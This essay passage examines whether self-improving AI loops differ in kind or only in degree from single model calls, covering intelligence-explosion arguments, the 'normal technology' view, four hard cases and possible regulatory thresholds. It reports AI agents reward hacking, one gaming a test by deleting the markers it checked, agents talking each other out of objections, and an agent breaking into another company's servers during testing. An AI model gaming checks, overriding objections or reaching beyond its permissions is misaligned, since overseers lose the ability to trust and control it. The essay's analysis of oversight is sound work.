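- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s it produced less than one.
- One slow step can hold up the whole process, however fast the others become.
- Energy, materials and the laws of physics limit how far hardware can improve.
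- Exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains on tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction.

Thorstad also warns against assuming that rapid growth will continue. In 1960, researchers fitted a model to world population growth, and it implied an infinite population by 2026.

The last of the five reasons now looks weaker. Thorstad challenged believers in an intelligence explosion to name a plausible measure of ability that has grown exponentially, and METR's time horizons now fit that description. But a few years of exponential growth don't show that the growth will last through many rounds of self-improvement, as an intelligence explosion requires.

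The best reply on Amodei's behalf is that people could fall behind long before any intelligence explosion. Thorstad accepts that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. One or two such advances might be enough to outpace safety testing. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) similarly expects a year or more of rapid progress but no fast takeoff. A reader can therefore reject the intelligence explosion and still accept the fourth premise.

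### The argument for a difference in degree

The opposing argument has five premises:

1. A loop is a series of ordinary calls to a model.
2. Its failures are familiar ones, such as reward hacking, insecure software and excessive permissions.
3. People and institutions also repeat their work and revise their tools.
4. The word "self" is misleading when people set the goals, tests and budgets.
5. The main limits on AI's power are outside the AI, so self-improvement does not remove them.

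Sceptics infer too much from the undisputed fact that a loop consists of ordinary calls. A bank run also consists of ordinary withdrawals, which might do no harm if spread over a year but can make a bank fail when each one frightens the next customer into making another. A sceptic may answer, correctly, that anyone who understands the customers and how they influence one another could predict the run. For the same reason, a tester has to examine how the calls in a loop affect one another as well as the calls themselves.

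There is good evidence for the claim that the failures are familiar. Reward hacking is much older than today's agents. Chan and colleagues describe a program trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It left the course and turned in circles for points instead of finishing the race. But that program also worked in a loop, acting, seeing the result and acting again. Its failure shows that reward hacking is an old danger, but loops can still be a source of it.

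Sceptics can rightly reply that existing remedies were enough for Lemkin's database, since an ordinary precaution would have protected it. The same reply is less convincing for OpenAI's agents. Better isolation would have limited the damage, but no standard software test checks whether agents talk each other out of their objections.

The comparison with institutions is most closely associated with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who view AI as a "normal technology", like electricity. In their original essay, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They don't mean that AI is harmless, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out that cars and social media also changed society in ways nobody predicted. They want institutions that can adapt to surprises.

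An agent that edits its scaffold has precedents in companies that rewrite their procedures and scientists who build instruments that help them build better ones. But copies of a model have the same weights, whereas a company's employees differ in training and experience. Salvaggio argues that recursive improvement needs varied input, which copies of one model don't supply. If so, such loops should improve more slowly than enthusiasts expect. That would support the sceptic, but the copies should also share more of their mistakes, which would not. A developer can add variety by using several companies' models, real test results and human reviewers, so this difference from human institutions is again one of degree.

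### Whose goals, and whose limits

Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" in self-improvement is, and quotes a technical paper's statement that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human ...". In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, a benchmark score replaced a person's judgment of each new version, but people had chosen the benchmark.

Salvaggio also describes an experiment in which researchers gave models the questions behind unpublished conference papers and had the papers' authors grade the models' work. The models could build the software for an experiment, but they didn't make good use of feedback or abandon approaches that had clearly failed. This supports the view that people are still essential to the process, at least in research without a simple score.

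The objection is that choosing a signal does not give people control over what an agent does to raise it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, researchers chose a test to detect invented tool results, and one version of the agent passed by removing the markers the test relied on. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with successors, the model even judged its own training examples.

A sceptic can fairly reply that people remain responsible for what these systems do, and Chan and colleagues, who take the dangers of agency seriously, agree. They compare developers to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. The word "self" in "self-improving" is therefore a bad guide to who should answer for the damage. But the argument for a difference in kind is about prediction and control, and an employer can be responsible for an employee without being able to predict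 or stop what the employee does.

The last premise concerns limits outside the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, rather than when companies develop it. Users, companies and governments can intervene at many points between a new ability and its effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor say this would remain true even if AI improved itself, because a system can't remove external limits by redesigning itself.

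The Hugging Face break-in is a difficult case for this view because it happened during testing, before release. A defender could reply that agents able to reach other companies' servers were already deployed in the sense that matters, but that would mean deployment begins inside the laboratory, before customers, competitors or most regulators can intervene.

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects more generally that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, at least at first, this doesn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically sound, but it gives no evidence that AI is different.

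In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls the normal-technology framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gives recursive self-improvement as a possible example. This position is more cautious than the 2025 guide's.

In a note that September, Narayanan argued that such a discontinuity is not close. Delegating tasks to AI doesn't automate the whole process, and even full automation doesn't guarantee faster progress. At many software companies, AI writes nearly all the code, but new versions ship only moderately faster and the benefit to users is unclear. Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people can specify well, leaving them the hard-to-specify work between tasks.

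Ordinary software is an imperfect precedent for AI research because its benefits depend on customers changing how they work, while a laboratory that uses its own agents has fewer people to convince. In the same note, Narayanan, the leading advocate of "normal technology", says the human bottleneck is good for safety and thinks the balance could break if a company closed the loop completely. He and the head of Anthropic therefore agree that a fully closed loop would be dangerous, and disagree mainly about how close it is.

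### Four hard cases

Clear examples tend to favour one side of this question. A chatbot giving a single answer is obviously different from a group of agents hacking a company. The four cases below are harder to classify, and the four tests for a distinct risk give different results for each.

| Case | Can it fail in ways single calls cannot? | Does harm per call rise? | Do tests of single calls miss the failures? | Does it need its own safeguards? |
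|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very long reasoning call | No, since it is a single call | No later calls to compare, but errors per step can rise | No, if the test is as long as the real task | Few |
| A loop with no tools | Partly | Possibly | Yes | Few |
| An agent that edits only its notes | Yes | Yes, if nobody notices a bad note | Yes | Yes |
| A company improving its agents with those agents | Partly | Unknown | Yes | Yes |

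A reasoning model may write thousands of words in a single call before it answers. Each word depends on the ones before it, so the model is responding to its own earlier output even though the scaffold feeds nothing back. Accuracy can also fall as the call gets longer, as it did in Zhao's chains of calculations. If a scaffold split the same reasoning into ten pieces and returned each piece to the model, the call would become a loop but the text would hardly change, so counting calls is a poor way to tell where looping begins. Still, a long call can't run a test halfway through or change a file and see what happens, and a developer can test the whole call at once.

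Pan and colleagues' essay editor is a loop with no tools. Its scores were inflated because of a history that the loop had produced. Testing single calls without that history would have missed the problem, although a single call given the same history would also have produced inflated scores. Looping adds a mechanism here but almost no danger, because the result is a worse essay, and a person who reads it before using it needs no special safeguard.

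**An agent that edits only its notes**, and can't change its code or weights, is the only one of the four that clearly meets every test, though it may sound like the safest kind of self-changing agent. As with the customer-service agent that learned to grant refunds, one bad lesson can spoil more and more tasks until somebody finds it, and tests run before the agent recorded the lesson don't cover it. The operator therefore has to review the notes as well as the model.

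This agent would not stand out on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, because it writes no code. A sceptic might fairly compare it to an employee with a notebook. In both cases, the permissions they are given limit the damage they can do. An agent that can only draft replies can't issue refunds, though it may still spread bad advice about them.

When a company uses its agents to improve those agents, the loop includes people as well as software, so the "self" being improved is the company. Part of this loop is older than agents. According to Anthropic, its staff once copied short pieces of code from chatbots into their text editors. A faulty data filter could have affected a new model that way, with a person carrying out every step. Whether harm now grows from one generation to the next depends on how faults pass to successors and whether progress speeds up further progress, and nobody has measured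 either well enough to say.

The other two tests give clearer results. Evaluators have to watch the company to learn how much faster it is working or which checks its staff have stopped doing, because scoring a model's separate answers won't show either. The evaluators in Amodei's plan would examine training processes as well as finished models, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's employees.

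So the best evidence for a new mechanism comes from a modest agent with a file of notes. The company example has the greatest potential for harm but the weakest evidence for a new mechanism. People who ask only whether looping is "different in kind" will tend to confuse how new a risk is with how serious it is.

### How more of the same can cross a threshold

A gradual change can have a sudden effect without any new mechanism. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980, computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, but people found the error by comparing the different warning systems. Suppose such a comparison takes ten minutes. Cutting a system's wait before responding from 15 minutes to five would leave too little time to catch the mistake, even if nothing else changed. Error amplification has a similar threshold,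 where each mistake starts to cause more than one other on average.

The same reasoning applies to the pace of AI development. Suppose a safety team needs four months to assess each new model and can assess only one at a time. If a model arrives every six months, the team finishes each assessment with two months to spare. If progress doubles in speed, a model arrives every three months. After two years, the team will have assessed six models out of eight, and the backlog will keep growing even if no model is stranger or less honest than the last.

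This is the most defensible version of the claim that AI could improve faster than people can respond, because it assumes only a doubling of speed. The company could prevent the problem by releasing models less often, hiring a second team or starting assessments during training. AI could also speed up the assessments, but people would then have to decide how much to trust one model's report on another.

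Handing more of the work to AI could also cross a threshold. Suppose that developing a new model takes 100 important decisions, and AI makes 50 of them, then 90, then 99. Each step is a change in degree. If the last human decision is whether to use the new model, a person can still stop the process, so handing over that decision matters more than handing over the previous 49. But people may lose control before then if they have to approve work that nobody has had time to understand.

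Anyone who predicts a threshold has to say where it is and give evidence that a real system is near it. The missile and assessment examples have clear thresholds only because they use invented numbers.

### Where a rule could draw the line

A law can set a threshold even when risk changes gradually. A minimum driving age is useful because it is easy to check and roughly follows the risk, even though people don't become safe drivers on a particular birthday. A rule about agents could work in the same way, even if looping differs from single calls only in degree. The difficulty is choosing a threshold that officials can check and companies can't easily avoid.

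Chan and colleagues regard agency as a matter of degree, yet they suggest barring systems above some level of agency from sensitive fields such as energy, finance, health care and criminal justice. The strictest rule would then apply where mistakes do the most harm. But officials would first need a way to measure agency, and two of the four characteristics, acting as if towards an objective and planning over time, are hard to measure from outside.

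A rule that covered every loop would be easier to apply, but it would include the harmless essay editor and leave out a single call whose output goes straight to a live database. Mitchell and colleagues draw the line at new code, but they define it in two ways. Their table puts any model that writes and runs new code at the top level, which would include most coding agents. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would leave out a coding agent confined to an isolated folder. The narrower definition is better for a rule because it focuses on the constraints and whether they hold.

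Narayanan proposes regulating the closed loop of AI development, which he considers a more important and practical target than the computing power used in training. The proposal has unusually wide appeal. OpenAI also says, in a post Narayanan quotes, that fully autonomous self-improvement should not go ahead unless it can be done safely. But a company could technically keep the loop open by having one employee approve everything. A workable rule would have to require that the people involved have enough time and information to refuse, and that the work actually stops when they do.
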